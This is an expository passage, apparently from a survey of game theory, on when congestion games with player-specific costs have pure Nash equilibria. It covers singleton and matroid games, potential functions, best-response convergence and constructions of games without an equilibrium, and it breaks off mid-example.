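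The game still has two pure equilibria. At $(3,1,2)$ each player is alone on their favorite resource and has cost $-2/3$, the lowest in the game. At $(2,3,1)$ each is alone on their second choice and has cost $-1/3$. Nobody moves to their favorite because they would have to share it, at a cost of $1/3$. At every profile in the cycle exactly two players want to move. A move by one continues the cycle, and a move by the other ends it at an equilibrium, so the cycle continues only if the first of these players is the one who moves every time. Milchtaich also notes that, in three-player games without ties, every endless sequence of best responses eventually settles into a six-profile cycle of this form.

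Some restrictions on the cost functions rule out cycles. For example, if every cost is proportional to load, the game has a potential function that is a product.

### Adding players one at a time

The existence proof adds players one at a time and restores equilibrium after each entry. A single player is in equilibrium on their lowest-cost resource. Suppose that $k-1$ players are in equilibrium, and call the load on each resource its base load. Player $k$ enters and plays a best response.

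The resource that player $k$ joins has one user more than its base load, and every other resource is at its base load. Players on the other resources have the same costs as before, and their alternatives have not improved, so they stay. Only a player who shares the newcomer's resource can gain by moving. If none of them can, the profile is an equilibrium and the round ends. Otherwise, one of them moves to a best response. The resource they leave returns to its base load, and the one they join now has the extra user, so the next player to move, if any, must come from there.

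No player moves twice in the same round. When a player moves to resource $j$, it has one user more than its base load and all other resources are at their base loads. This is the worst moment to be on $j$ and the best moment to be looking elsewhere. For the rest of the round $j$ never has a higher load than this, and no other resource has a lower one. Since costs never fall with load, $j$ remains a best response for that player. Round $k$ therefore takes at most $k$ steps, counting the newcomer's entry, and it ends in an equilibrium for $k$ players. All $n$ rounds together take at most

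$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

steps.

A small example shows the chain of displacements. Three jobs choose among three servers, with these costs ("shared" means by two jobs or by all three):

| | A alone | A shared | B alone | B shared | C at any load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Job 2 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Job 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Job 1 enters on server A and job 2 on server B, each at a cost of 1. Job 3 then joins job 1 on A at a cost of 2. This raises job 1's cost to 4, so job 1 moves to B, where sharing with job 2 costs it 3. Job 2's cost on B is now 4, so it moves to C at a cost of 3. Job 1 is now alone on B, and its cost falls to 2. Going back to A would cost it 4, and the profile is an equilibrium. The method has taken five steps, within the bound of six for three players.

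In each step, the algorithm compares the costs of at most $r$ resources for at most $n$ players, so its running time is polynomial in the number of players and resources. For 30 drivers with two routes each, it needs at most 465 steps, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check more than a billion profiles. The equilibrium it finds may have a high social cost, because the method does not account for the delay that players cause one another.

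### Starting from any profile

The algorithm controls which players are in the game, but drivers already on the road have no such control. Milchtaich therefore proves a second theorem for the case where all $n$ players are present from the start. From any profile, some sequence of at most $r\,n(n+1)/2$ best-response steps leads to a pure equilibrium.

The proof again takes the players one at a time, but players whose turn has not come now remain on their starting resources instead of staying out of the game. Suppose players $1$ to $k-1$ are at a best response and it is player $k$'s turn. If player $k$ moves from resource $s$, the resource it joins gains a user and $s$ loses one.

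The extra user causes a chain of displacements like the one above. Each of the $k$ players moves at most once, so the chain has at most $k$ steps. If someone in this chain moves to $s$ and stays, the vacancy is filled and all $k$ players are content. Otherwise, the only move any of them may want is to the vacant place on $s$. If so, one of them takes it and leaves a vacancy on another resource, which someone else may want to fill, and so on.

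This second chain also ends. Let $b_j$ be the load on resource $j$ when it has no vacancy, which we call its full load. A player $i$ who fills a vacancy on $j$ brings it up to full load and has cost $c^i_j(b_j)$. The resource they leave was also at full load, so each move takes a player to a resource with a lower full-load cost for them. They therefore never return to a resource they have left, and each player moves at most $r-1$ times. Only a move to the vacancy can lower a player's cost, so once no player would gain by filling it, all players are at a best response. The two chains take at most $k + k(r-1) = rk$ steps, and summing this over all players gives the bound.

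By the theorem, some sequence of best responses leads to a pure equilibrium, but players need not follow it. If they move in random order, however, their best responses converge to a pure equilibrium with probability 1. Suppose that at every step each player who wants to move has a probability of at least $\varepsilon > 0$ of moving next, and that ties between best responses are broken at random. Let $L = r\,n(n+1)/2$. In any $L$ consecutive steps, the players reach an equilibrium with probability at least some $p > 0$, where $p = \varepsilon^L$ if no best responses tie. The probability that they have not reached one after $mL$ steps is therefore at most $(1-p)^m$, which tends to zero as $m$ grows.

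*A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* (Takazawa, 2024) compares singleton games with common costs to those with player-specific costs. With common costs, every sequence of best responses is short, regardless of the order in which players move. With player-specific costs, a short sequence exists from every starting profile, but other sequences may never end. Both results have counterparts for matroid games.

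### How long random best responses take

Convergence with probability 1 can still be very slow, and the bound in the proof is almost useless for estimating how long it takes. With three players and three resources, $L$ is 18, and if $\varepsilon = 1/3$, the guaranteed probability of reaching an equilibrium within 18 steps is about one in 387 million. Convergence is much faster in the cyclic example, where two players want to move at each profile in the cycle and one of those two moves leads to an equilibrium. If both moves are equally likely, the players reach an equilibrium from the cycle in two steps on average.

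In *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics in Player-specific Congestion Games*, Ackermann and Röglin (2008) studied the expected time to reach an equilibrium when each player has two options. They draw the game as a graph whose points are the resources and whose lines are the players, each joining that player's two options. If the graph is a tree with $n$ points, common costs can replace the player-specific costs without changing any player's preferences. The players therefore cannot cycle, and they reach an equilibrium within $2n^2$ best responses in any order.

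If the graph is a circle, a cycle is possible only when all players have the kind of preferences in Milchtaich's example and their favorites all lie in the same direction around the circle. Milchtaich's game is the three-player case. In these games, the number of players who want to leave their favorite resource always equals the number who want to return to theirs. If the next player to move is drawn at random from those who want to, the number of players on their favorites is equally likely to rise or fall by one. This number follows a random walk that stops when everyone or no one is on their favorite. If $k$ of the $n$ players start on their favorites, the walk takes $k(n-k)$ steps on average, which is 2 steps for the three-player game and 2,500 for a hundred players who start evenly divided.

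For singleton games in general, Ackermann and Röglin conjecture that the expected convergence time can grow faster than any polynomial. They count how many players each resource has above or below its equilibrium load. On a circle, these surpluses and shortages move around and cancel when they meet, and new ones never appear. They designed larger games, also arranged in a ring, in which two surpluses meeting at the same resource can create a new surplus and a new shortage. They simulated games with up to 555 resources and about 171,000 players, averaging over at least 100 runs for each size. The number of steps appeared to grow faster than any polynomial, perhaps exponentially, though they could not prove it. Even if convergence is this slow, an equilibrium of these games can be computed quickly by adding players one at a time.

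### Where the proof uses monotone costs and equal weights

The existence proof uses monotone costs to show that a player who has moved stays content for the rest of the round. In matching pennies, costs are not monotone and this claim fails. Odd, who wants the pennies to differ, enters first and chooses heads. Even enters and also chooses heads, because sharing lowers Even's cost. Odd then moves to tails. This returns heads to its base load of one user but makes Even worse off, so Even follows Odd to tails. Even has now moved twice in the same round, and the two players keep switching forever.

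The argument that nobody moves twice needs equal weights, because one player's departure must exactly cancel another's arrival. If a car joins a road and a truck that counts as three cars leaves because of it, the load falls to two below its base level, and drivers who had settled elsewhere may want to switch to that road. If a truck arrives and a car leaves, the load is still two above its base level. The argument fails in both cases, and Milchtaich gives a weighted game with three players and three resources that has no pure equilibrium.

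The two-resource proof, by contrast, also works with weights. The total weight is constant, so one resource is still at its lowest load when the other is at its highest, and the player who switches adds the same weight to a resource every time they join it. The argument about two players taking best responses also holds with weights. A pure equilibrium therefore still exists when animals eat at different rates, if there are only two patches or two animals. This matters for the ecological application because experimenters have observed differences in competitive ability or dominance in sticklebacks, cichlids, mallards and goldfish.

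Konishi, LeBreton and Weber (1997), in *Equilibria in a model with partial rivalry*, derived the same class of games from three conditions. A player's payoff must not depend on how the users of other resources are spread across those resources, it must depend on how many users share the player's own resource, not who they are, and it must not rise with their number. They show that a pure equilibrium may not exist if any one of these conditions fails.

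### Equilibria that no group wants to leave

Under those conditions, Konishi and colleagues prove that the game has a *strong equilibrium*, from which no group of players can switch together so that every member gains. This is a stronger result than Milchtaich's from 1996. *Crowding Games are Sequentially Solvable* (Milchtaich, 1998) gives an argument that leads from any pure equilibrium to a strong one.

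Suppose that the players are in equilibrium and a group could switch resources with a gain for all its members. If the switch raised the load on some resource $j$, some member $i$ would have joined $j$, at a cost of at least $c^i_j(x_j+1)$. By the equilibrium condition, that is no less than $i$'s cost before the switch, so $i$ would not have gained. Hence no load can rise, and since the loads always add up to $n$, none can fall. The members of the group have only exchanged resources among themselves. Costs outside the group are unchanged, and the new profile is also an equilibrium, because the alternatives cost the same as before. Each such exchange lowers the social cost, so after finitely many exchanges the players reach an equilibrium that no group wants to leave.

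In the cyclic example, the equilibrium $(2,3,1)$ is not strong. No player can lower their cost by moving alone, but if all three moved to their favorite resources at once, they would reach $(3,1,2)$ and each player's cost would fall from $-1/3$ to $-2/3$.

Players who anticipate later choices can sometimes reach the outcome that a group agreement would produce. In the same paper, Milchtaich considers a version of the game in which each player chooses once, in a fixed order, seeing the earlier choices and anticipating the later ones. He proves that for every order such play can end in a pure equilibrium of the original game, which gives a second proof that one exists. In the cyclic example, the result is $(3,1,2)$ for every order. The first player can safely take their favorite resource because the other two will then do best by taking their own favorites.

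The result depends on each player using a single resource. Milchtaich gives a three-player game with common costs in which players can use more than one resource. The first player takes an extra resource, at a small cost, to keep the second player from using it. Once the others have chosen, the first player would rather drop it, so the outcome is not an equilibrium.

### Listing every equilibrium with two resources

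The methods so far find one equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria in Two-Resource Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Khanchouche, Sbabou and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to describe all equilibria of games with two resources, without using a potential or a sequence of improvement steps.

Call the resources $a$ and $b$, and suppose first that no player is ever indifferent between them. For each player $i$, let the threshold $p_i$ be the highest load on $a$ at which player $i$ would stay there, that is, the largest $p$ with

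$$c^i_a(p) < c^i_b(n+1-p),$$

or 0 if player $i$ would leave $a$ even when alone on it. At an equilibrium with $\alpha$ users on $a$, every player on $a$ must have a threshold of at least $\alpha$. Every player on $b$ must have a threshold of at most $\alpha$, since otherwise they would want to become user number $\alpha + 1$ of resource $a$.

The only value of $\alpha$ that satisfies both conditions is the largest number such that at least $\alpha$ players have thresholds of $\alpha$ or more. (A scientist's h-index is defined the same way, with papers as players and citations as thresholds.) Players with thresholds above $\alpha$ must use $a$, and those with thresholds below $\alpha$ must use $b$. Players with a threshold of exactly $\alpha$ are content on either, and any of them can fill the remaining places on $a$.

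In one of the paper's examples, six players have thresholds 4, 3, 1, 3, 3 and 3. Five players have a threshold of at least 3 but only one has a threshold of at least 4, so $\alpha = 3$. Player 1 always uses $a$ and player 3 always uses $b$. Two of the other four players take the remaining places on $a$. There are six ways to choose these two, so the game has exactly six pure equilibria.

If players can be indifferent between the resources, the loads may differ from one equilibrium to another. Each player then needs a second threshold for $b$, and the same rule gives a maximum load for each resource. Every pair of loads within both maximums occurs at some equilibrium. In an example with five players, the maximums are 4 for $a$ and 3 for $b$, so $a$ can have 4, 3 or 2 users. There are 1, 10 and 10 equilibria with these loads, 21 in all.

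Khanchouche and colleagues could not confirm that their algorithms run in polynomial time. With 1,000 players, their programs took 8 seconds without ties and 60 seconds with them. Listing every equilibrium cannot take polynomial time in general, because there may be too many. For example, 30 players who all have threshold 15 have 155,117,520 equilibria. However, the thresholds compactly describe the whole set, and finding them takes at most about $n$ comparisons per player.

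These equilibria can differ a good deal in social cost. In the paper's experiments with 1,000 players, the worst equilibrium had about 3.5 times the social cost of the best. Without ties, all the equilibria have the same loads, so they would also have the same social cost if the players had common costs. With player-specific costs, the social cost also depends on which of the flexible players use which resource. When there are no ties, one can find the lowest-cost equilibrium by ranking the flexible players by $c^i_a(\alpha) - c^i_b(n-\alpha)$, the extra cost to each of using $a$ rather than $b$, and giving the free places on $a$ to those with the lowest values. Giving the places to those with the highest values produces the highest-cost equilibrium, so one can find both without listing all the equilibria.

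## Strategy sets and cost functions that keep equilibria in existence

Milchtaich's theorem covers players who use one resource each. Many players need several at once, such as the cables that connect a firm's offices or the roads that make up a route. With player-specific costs, these games may have no pure equilibrium. Existence can be guaranteed either by restricting the players' strategy sets, which allows any costs that never fall with load, or by restricting how the players' cost functions can differ, which allows any strategy sets.

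*Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific and Weighted Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006) proves that a game with player-specific costs has a pure equilibrium if each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid and no resource's cost falls as its load increases. The proof extends Milchtaich's method of adding players one at a time, and it gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an equilibrium.

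### Restoring a cheapest base with one swap

Matroids are defined by an exchange property. If a resource is in one base but not in another, some resource from the other base can replace it, and the result is still a base. For example, the spanning trees of a connected network are the bases of a matroid. Suppose a firm connects four offices with three cables. Removing one cable splits the offices into two groups. Any other spanning tree has a cable between these groups, and adding that cable reconnects all the offices.

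The number of bases can be very large. Ten offices have 45 possible cables and $10^8$ spanning trees. The firm can still find a cheapest tree quickly by considering the cables in order of increasing price and renting each one that does not form a loop with those already rented. The same greedy method finds a cheapest basis of any matroid.

The existence proof also uses the fact that if one cable in a firm's cheapest tree becomes more expensive, the firm can restore a cheapest tree by swapping at most one cable. It either keeps that cable or replaces it with the cheapest one that reconnects the two parts left by removing it.

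For matroids in general, let $B$ be the old base and $B'$ a minimum-cost base after the cost increase. If $B$ no longer has minimum cost, the resource $r$ whose cost rose is in $B$ but not in $B'$. By a standard theorem, one can pair the resources found only in $B$ with those found only in $B'$ so that each pair is a valid swap in $B$. Swaps that don't involve $r$ saved nothing before the increase, and they still save nothing because their costs have not changed. The swap that removes $r$ therefore saves at least as much as moving from $B$ to $B'$, so making it alone produces a minimum-cost base.

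### Adding one resource at a time

Ackermann and colleagues represent a player's strategy by tokens, one on each resource the player uses. The players start with no tokens and receive them one at a time. A player who still lacks some tokens chooses among smaller sets of resources, but these sets are also the bases of a matroid, so the exchange property holds throughout.

Suppose the players are in equilibrium with the tokens they have, and call the current load on each resource its base load. One player then receives a new token. By the greedy property, this player can make a best response by placing the new token and leaving their other tokens where they are. The chosen resource now has one more user than its base load.

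Only players with a token on that resource may now want to change strategy, and each needs to move only that token. When one does, the resource returns to its base load and another resource has the extra user. As in the singleton proof, there is never more than one resource with an extra user. This step fails in a road network because a driver who leaves one road may have to join two others.

The moves must end because no token returns to a resource it has left. Let $b_r$ be the base load of resource $r$. When player $i$ moves a token from $r$ to $r'$, the resource $r$ has an extra user before the move and $r'$ has one after it, so

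$$c^i_{r'}(b_{r'}+1) < c^i_r(b_r+1).$$

The token's cost with one extra user falls at every move, so the token visits each resource at most once. With $n$ players, $m$ resources and at most $k$ resources per player, there are at most $nk$ tokens, and a round takes at most $nmk$ moves. There are at most $nk$ rounds, so the players reach an equilibrium of the full game within $n^2mk^2$ moves.

For example, let two firms each connect the same three offices. Each needs any two of the cables A, B and C, at these costs:

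| | A alone | A shared | B alone | B shared | C alone | C shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Firm 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

Firm 1 places its first token on A, and firm 2 does the same at a cost of 2. Firm 1's cost on A rises to 5, so it moves its token to B. Firm 1 then places its second token on C for 4 rather than share A for 5. Firm 2 also places its second token on C at a cost of 4. This raises firm 1's cost there to 7, so firm 1 moves that token to A. Firm 1 now rents A and B for 7, firm 2 rents A and C for 5, and neither can lower its cost by switching. The firms have placed four tokens and moved two, well within the bound of 48.

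The 2009 journal version adds that from every strategy profile, some short sequence of improvement steps leads to an equilibrium. Ackermann bounds its length by $2n^2mk^2$. The proof starts with all tokens in place but frozen, and releases them one by one. When a released token moves, one resource gains a user and another loses one. Two chains of moves then restore equilibrium, as in Milchtaich's second theorem.

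Unlike Milchtaich's theorem, this theorem concerns improvement steps in general. A player with some frozen tokens may make an improvement step that is not a best response in the full game. Ackermann left open whether a short sequence of best responses always exists. Some sequences of best responses never end, because best responses can cycle even in singleton games, which are a special case of matroid games.

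### Weights, priorities and the costliest resource

Matroid games also keep their equilibria under some changes to how costs depend on the users. For players who have weights but share the same cost functions, Ackermann and colleagues prove existence by listing the costs of all resources from highest to lowest. When a player swaps one resource for another with a lower cost, the cost of the resource they leave does not rise, and the one they join costs less than the one they left did before the swap. Each swap makes the list smaller in dictionary order, with ties between equal costs broken by load, so the swaps must end.

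This argument works only if players can reach their best responses through single swaps that each lower their cost. Ackermann gives a weighted game with two players and four resources in which best responses can cycle because one player exchanges two resources at once.

*Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (Takazawa, 2024) describes an extension to costs that depend on exactly which players share a resource. For example, two programs that compete for the same memory may slow a server more than any other pair does. A matroid game of this kind has a pure equilibrium if adding users never lowers a resource's cost and all its users pay the same. Without the last condition, a pure equilibrium may not exist, as in Milchtaich's singleton game with both weights and player-specific costs.

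The identity of the users also matters when some players have priority over others. In *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities*, Takazawa lets each resource rank the players, and higher-priority players delay lower-priority ones. These delays can be finite, whereas a 2008 model shut lower-priority players out completely. Singleton and matroid games still have a pure equilibrium when costs are player-specific and every resource has its own ranking.

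Some players care about the cost of their most expensive resource instead of their total cost, such as a firm whose network is only as fast as its slowest cable. In a matroid, a base with the lowest total cost also has the lowest possible maximum cost. Otherwise its most expensive resource would cost more than every resource in some other base, and swapping it for one of those would lower the total. An equilibrium of the usual game therefore remains one if some players minimize the maximum, or a weighted average of the maximum and the total. Takazawa's paper on complementarities uses this property to extend the existence result to player-specific matroid games, provided that the two parts of the cost rank resources consistently. If a firm's cost combines total rent with maximum delay, and the cheapest cables are the slowest, the argument fails and the game may have no pure equilibrium.

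### One resource against two

Matroids are the most general strategy sets for which this guarantee holds, in the following sense. When costs are never negative, a player loses nothing by ignoring any strategy that contains another. If the strategies left after removing these are not the bases of a matroid, Ackermann and colleagues can build a two-player game with no pure equilibrium. In this game, each player's strategy set is a copy of the original collection, and the player-specific costs are positive and never fall with load.

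The construction relies on the fact that every such collection contains three resources $a$, $b$ and $c$ for which, given suitable costs on all other resources, the player must choose between $a$ and the pair $b$, $c$. If $a$ costs clearly less than $b$ and $c$ together, every cheapest strategy contains $a$ but neither $b$ nor $c$. If $a$ costs clearly more, every cheapest strategy contains $b$ and $c$ but not $a$. One can then choose which resources players 1 and 2 share, and set the costs so that one of them can always lower their cost by switching.

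A small game shows how this can happen. Player 1 chooses between $\{p\}$ and $\{e,f\}$, and player 2 between $\{f\}$ and $\{e,g\}$. Only $e$ and $f$ can have two users. At load $x$, the cost of $e$ is $4x$ for player 1 and $2x$ for player 2, while the cost of $f$ is $2x$ for player 1 and $4x$ for player 2. The cost of $p$ is 9 for player 1, and the cost of $g$ is 3 for player 2.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 | Who gains by switching |
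|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p} | {f} | 9 | 4 | player 1 (to 8) |
| {e,f} | {f} | 8 | 8 | player 2 (to 7) |
| {e,f} | {e,g} | 10 | 7 | player 1 (to 9) |
| {p} | {e,g} | 9 | 5 | player 2 (to 4) |

Each switch leads to the next row, and the last switch leads back to the first row, so the game has no pure equilibrium. When player 1 uses both $e$ and $f$, the players must share one of them. Player 1 would rather share $f$, where a second user adds 2 to player 1's cost instead of 4. Player 2 would rather share $e$, for the same reason.

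The result concerns what each player's strategy set alone can guarantee. A game outside the matroid class may still have an equilibrium because the players' resources overlap favorably or because their cost functions have a special form.

### Costs proportional to load

In the game above, each player's cost on a resource is a constant times the load. In a singleton game, costs of this form guarantee a pure equilibrium. They also guarantee the finite improvement property, which general player-specific costs do not.

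Tiemann (2007), in *Selfish Routing with Incomplete Information*, motivates player-specific costs with players who agree on how delay is defined but expect different amounts of it. Suppose a link's delay is its load divided by its capacity, and nobody is certain of the capacity. If a player's expected value of one divided by the capacity is $a$, that player expects a delay of $a$ times the load, so players with different beliefs have different coefficients.

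Let player $i$ pay $a_{i,j}\,x$ on resource $j$ at load $x$, with $a_{i,j} > 0$, and let $s_i$ be the resource that player $i$ uses. Gairing, Monien and Tiemann, in *Routing (Un-) Splittable Flow in Games with Player-Specific Linear Latency Functions* (2006), define the potential

$$\Phi(S) = \prod_{i} a_{i,s_i} \cdot \prod_{j} x_j!,$$

where $x_j! = 1 \cdot 2 \cdots x_j$ and $0! = 1$. Suppose player $i$ moves from resource $j$ to resource $k$. The coefficient $a_{i,k}$ replaces $a_{i,j}$, the factorial for $j$ loses its last factor, $x_j$, and the factorial for $k$ gains the factor $x_k+1$. All other factors stay the same, so

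$$\frac{\Phi(S')}{\Phi(S)} = \frac{a_{i,k}(x_k+1)}{a_{i,j}\,x_j} = \frac{C_i(S')}{C_i(S)}.$$

When a player changes strategy, the potential changes by the same ratio as that player's cost. Every improvement step therefore lowers the potential, so the game has the finite improvement property.

A product works here because it does not depend on the order in which players enter. In the earlier example, where a road costs $x$ for driver 1 and $2x$ for driver 2, the sum of their costs on entry depends on who enters first, but the product is 4 either way.

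To illustrate the potential, let two players choose between resources A and B. Player 1's cost is $2x$ on A and $3x$ on B, and player 2's cost is $4x$ on A and $5x$ on B.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 | Potential | Pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 4 | 8 | 2 · 4 · 2! = 16 | no |
| A | B | 2 | 5 | 2 · 5 = 10 | yes |
| B | A | 3 | 4 | 3 · 4 = 12 | yes |
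| B | B | 6 | 10 | 3 · 5 · 2! = 30 | no |

When both players are on A and player 2 moves to B, player 2's cost falls from 8 to 5 and the potential from 16 to 10, so both fall to five eighths of their former value. If player 1 moves instead, player 1's cost falls from 4 to 3 and the potential from 16 to 12, so both fall to three quarters.

The result depends on the exact form of the costs. Gairing and colleagues show that best responses can cycle in a three-player singleton game if a constant is added, so that player $i$ pays $a_{i,j}x + b_{i,j}$.

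It also depends on each player using one resource. Suppose two drivers travel along two stretches of road, each with two identical lanes. When $x$ drivers use a lane, its cost on the first stretch is $2x$ for driver 1 and $x$ for driver 2, and its cost on the second is $x$ for driver 1 and $2x$ for driver 2. The drivers start in the same lane on the first stretch and in different lanes on the second. Driver 1's total cost is $4 + 1 = 5$. If driver 1 changes lanes on both stretches, the drivers share a lane only on the second, and driver 1's cost falls to $2 + 2 = 4$. Driver 2's cost rises from 4 to 5, so driver 2 also changes both lanes. The drivers then share a lane only on the first stretch again, and the same moves can repeat forever.

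Each driver takes one lane from each stretch, so this is a matroid game and must have a pure equilibrium. The drivers reach one as soon as either of them changes lanes only where they are sharing. That change would be a best response, whereas the switches in the cycle are only improvement steps.

Weights can also make improvement steps cycle. Gairing and colleagues constructed a singleton game with proportional costs, 11 links and players of weights 1, 2 and 79, in which 23 improvement steps lead back to the starting state. They left open whether every weighted game of this kind has a pure equilibrium.

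### A common function with player-specific constants

Taking logarithms shows what the product potential has in common with Rosenthal's. The logarithm of $a_{i,j}x$ is $\log a_{i,j} + \log x$, which is a constant for the player plus a function common to all players. This change does not affect the preferences of a player who uses one resource, because the resource with the lowest cost also has the lowest logarithm. Rosenthal's function for the transformed game, with the players' constants added, is the logarithm of the product above.

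Mavronicolas and colleagues put both cases into one class. Each resource has a common function that never decreases as load rises, and each player has a constant for that resource. An operation such as addition or multiplication combines the two into the player's cost. They proved that every singleton game of this kind with equal weights has a generalized ordinal potential, so improvement steps cannot cycle. With multiplication, the common function need not be proportional to load, so on a road with load $x$, one driver's cost could be $x^2$ and another's $3x^2$.

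If player-specific constants are added to the common cost functions, Rosenthal's function plus the constants of the resources each player chooses is an exact potential for any strategy sets. Multiplying the common functions by such constants does not guarantee a pure equilibrium once players use several resources, and the game with resources $e$, $f$, $p$ and $g$ has none. Taking logarithms no longer turns the factors into added constants, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms.

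Additive constants guarantee less when players have weights. Mavronicolas and colleagues found a singleton game with three players and three resources in which best responses can cycle, though they proved that every three-player singleton game in their class has a pure equilibrium. Games with four players may have none, even when every resource has the same common function and the players' costs differ only by additive constants.

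If the common functions are linear, however, weighted games with additive constants have a *weighted potential* for any strategy sets. When a player switches strategies, this potential changes by the player's weight times the change in their cost. If each player's cost on entry is multiplied by their weight, the total is the same in any order of entry. In the earlier example, a car of weight 1 and a truck of weight 2 share a road whose cost equals the total weight on it. The weighted total is $1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 3 = 7$ if the car enters first and $2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 3 = 7$ if the truck does.

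### Cost functions that work for every strategy set

For players of equal weight, additive constants are almost the only difference that is safe under every strategy structure. The one other permissible difference is a positive factor for each player that is the same on all resources:

$$c^i_r(x) = \alpha_i f_r(x) + b_{i,r}, \qquad \alpha_i > 0.$$

For example, one driver may mind every minute of delay twice as much as another, and also pay a toll that the other does not. Dividing player $i$'s costs by $\alpha_i$ does not change which strategy is cheapest, and it leaves the common function $f_r(x)$ plus a constant. The potential is therefore

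$$\Phi(S) = \sum_{r} \sum_{k=1}^{x_r(S)} f_r(k) + \sum_i \sum_{r \in S_i} \frac{b_{i,r}}{\alpha_i},$$

which changes by $1/\alpha_i$ times the change in player $i$'s cost. The functions $f_r$ can take any form and may even fall with load.

The game with no pure equilibrium shows why the factor must be the same on every resource. On each resource, one player's cost function is a multiple of the other's, but the factor differs between resources. A second user adds twice as much to player 1's cost as to player 2's on $e$, but half as much on $f$.

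If costs rise with load, a similar game exists whenever these ratios differ. The construction replaces $e$ and $f$ with suitable numbers of copies, so that sharing all the copies of $e$ is worse for player 1 and sharing all the copies of $f$ is worse for player 2. Private resources with fixed costs then make each player switch strategies at the right moment. Extra players who have only one strategy can raise a resource's starting load, so the ratio must also be the same at every load. If each additional user always adds $\alpha$ times as much to one player's cost as to another's, the first player's cost function is $\alpha$ times the second's plus a constant, which is the form in the formula.

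With weighted players, the common functions must also be either all linear, possibly with a constant term, or all exponential. Exponential functions work because one can again rescale the costs on entry. If a player of weight $w$ raises the load from $x$ to $x+w$ and pays $e^{\phi(x+w)}$ with $\phi > 0$, multiplying this payment by $1 - e^{-\phi w}$ gives $e^{\phi(x+w)} - e^{\phi x}$. Whatever the order of entry, these differences add up to $e^{\phi X} - 1$, where $X$ is the final load.

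All these results assume that a resource's cost depends only on its own users. On a two-lane road, however, traffic in one direction can slow traffic in the other. Harks, Klimm and Matuschke (2020), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Resource Graph Games*, found which such effects preserve the guarantee for every strategy set when players have equal weights and common costs. The cost of resource $r$ must have the form

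$$c_r(x) = f_r(x_r) + \sum_{s \ne r} A_{rs}\,x_s, \qquad A_{rs} = A_{sr},$$

where $f_r$ can be any function. For any other form, there is a game without a pure equilibrium. The symmetry condition means that a car going north delays a car going south by as much as the southbound car delays it. A potential can then include their mutual delay once, and it changes correctly whichever of them moves. If the two delays differ, no single amount matches both drivers' changes in cost.

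Restricting strategies to matroid bases again allows more general costs. Harks and colleagues prove that matroid games with interacting resources and player-specific costs have pure equilibria under a condition they call local monotonicity. One application is a game in which each player chooses one resource and an attacker then divides a fixed budget equally among the resources with the highest load. The cost to a player on one of these resources is the resource's load plus its share of the budget. The theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium even though this cost can fall when another resource gains a user and ties for the highest load, since the attacker then splits the budget among more resources.

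## Player-specific games with no pure equilibrium

Congestion games with player-specific costs can reproduce any finite game when strategy sets and cost functions are unrestricted, so they need not have a pure equilibrium. Monderer proved this in *Multipotential Games*, which circulated as a manuscript in 2005 and appeared in print in 2007.

### Imitating any finite game

For two players, we write the original game as a table with a row for each action $a$ of player 1 and a column for each action $b$ of player 2, where $C_i(a,b)$ is player $i$'s cost in that cell. If some of a player's costs are negative, we add a constant to all of that player's costs, which doesn't change how they compare. We then create one resource $r(a,b)$ for each cell. Player 1's action $a$ becomes the strategy of using every resource in row $a$, and player 2's action $b$ becomes the strategy of using every resource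 in column $b$.

A row and a column cross in exactly one cell. When the players choose $a$ and $b$, the load on $r(a,b)$ is therefore 2, and no other resource has more than one user. Let every resource cost nothing at load 1, and let

$$c^i_{r(a,b)}(2) = C_i(a,b).$$

Player $i$'s total cost is then $C_i(a,b)$, as in the original game.

Matching pennies needs four resources. Even's heads is the row $\{r(H,H), r(H,T)\}$ and Even's tails is $\{r(T,H), r(T,T)\}$. Odd's heads is the column $\{r(H,H), r(T,H)\}$ and Odd's tails is $\{r(H,T), r(T,T)\}$. Adding 1 to each player's cost gives the winner a cost of 0 and the loser a cost of 2.

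| Even | Odd | Resource with two users | Cost to Even | Cost to Odd | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | r(H,H) | 0 | 2 | Odd |
| heads | tails | r(H,T) | 2 | 0 | Even |
| tails | tails | r(T,T) | 0 | 2 | Odd |
| tails | heads | r(T,H) | 2 | 0 | Even |

In every row, one of the players gains by switching, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Costs here never decrease with load, unlike in the singleton version of matching pennies. Even incurs a cost when sharing $r(H,T)$ or $r(T,H)$ with Odd, and Odd incurs a cost when sharing either of the other two resources with Even. Each player chooses between two disjoint pairs of resources, and swapping a single resource between the pairs does not produce a strategy, so the player's strategies are not the bases of a matroid.

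For $n$ players, the construction has one resource for each profile, and that resource has a nonzero cost only when all $n$ players use it. The proof that every exact potential game is a congestion game uses the same resources, but only to represent the part of the game in which all players have equal costs. With player-specific costs, these resources represent the whole game.

The construction also works on a road network. Even drives east along one of two streets, Odd drives south along one of two avenues, and each street shares a short stretch of road with each avenue. The four shared stretches are the four resources, and prohibitive costs on the other roads keep the drivers from turning off their routes. Monderer shows that a directed network with a single origin and a single destination is enough for any finite game. Therefore, no theorem about all player-specific games can guarantee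 more than the mixed equilibrium that Nash's theorem guarantees for all finite games.

### Small networks without an equilibrium

Even a game with two drivers on a triangle of roads can lack a pure equilibrium. *Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific Network Congestion Games* (Ackermann and Skopalik, 2008) uses such a triangle as a building block. Driver 1 travels from corner A to corner C, and driver 2 from corner B to corner A. Each can take the direct road or go through the third corner. The roads are two-way, and traffic in both directions counts toward a road's load.

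| Road | Driver 1 alone | Driver 2 alone | Either driver when sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| AC | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| BC | 3 | 4 | 10 |

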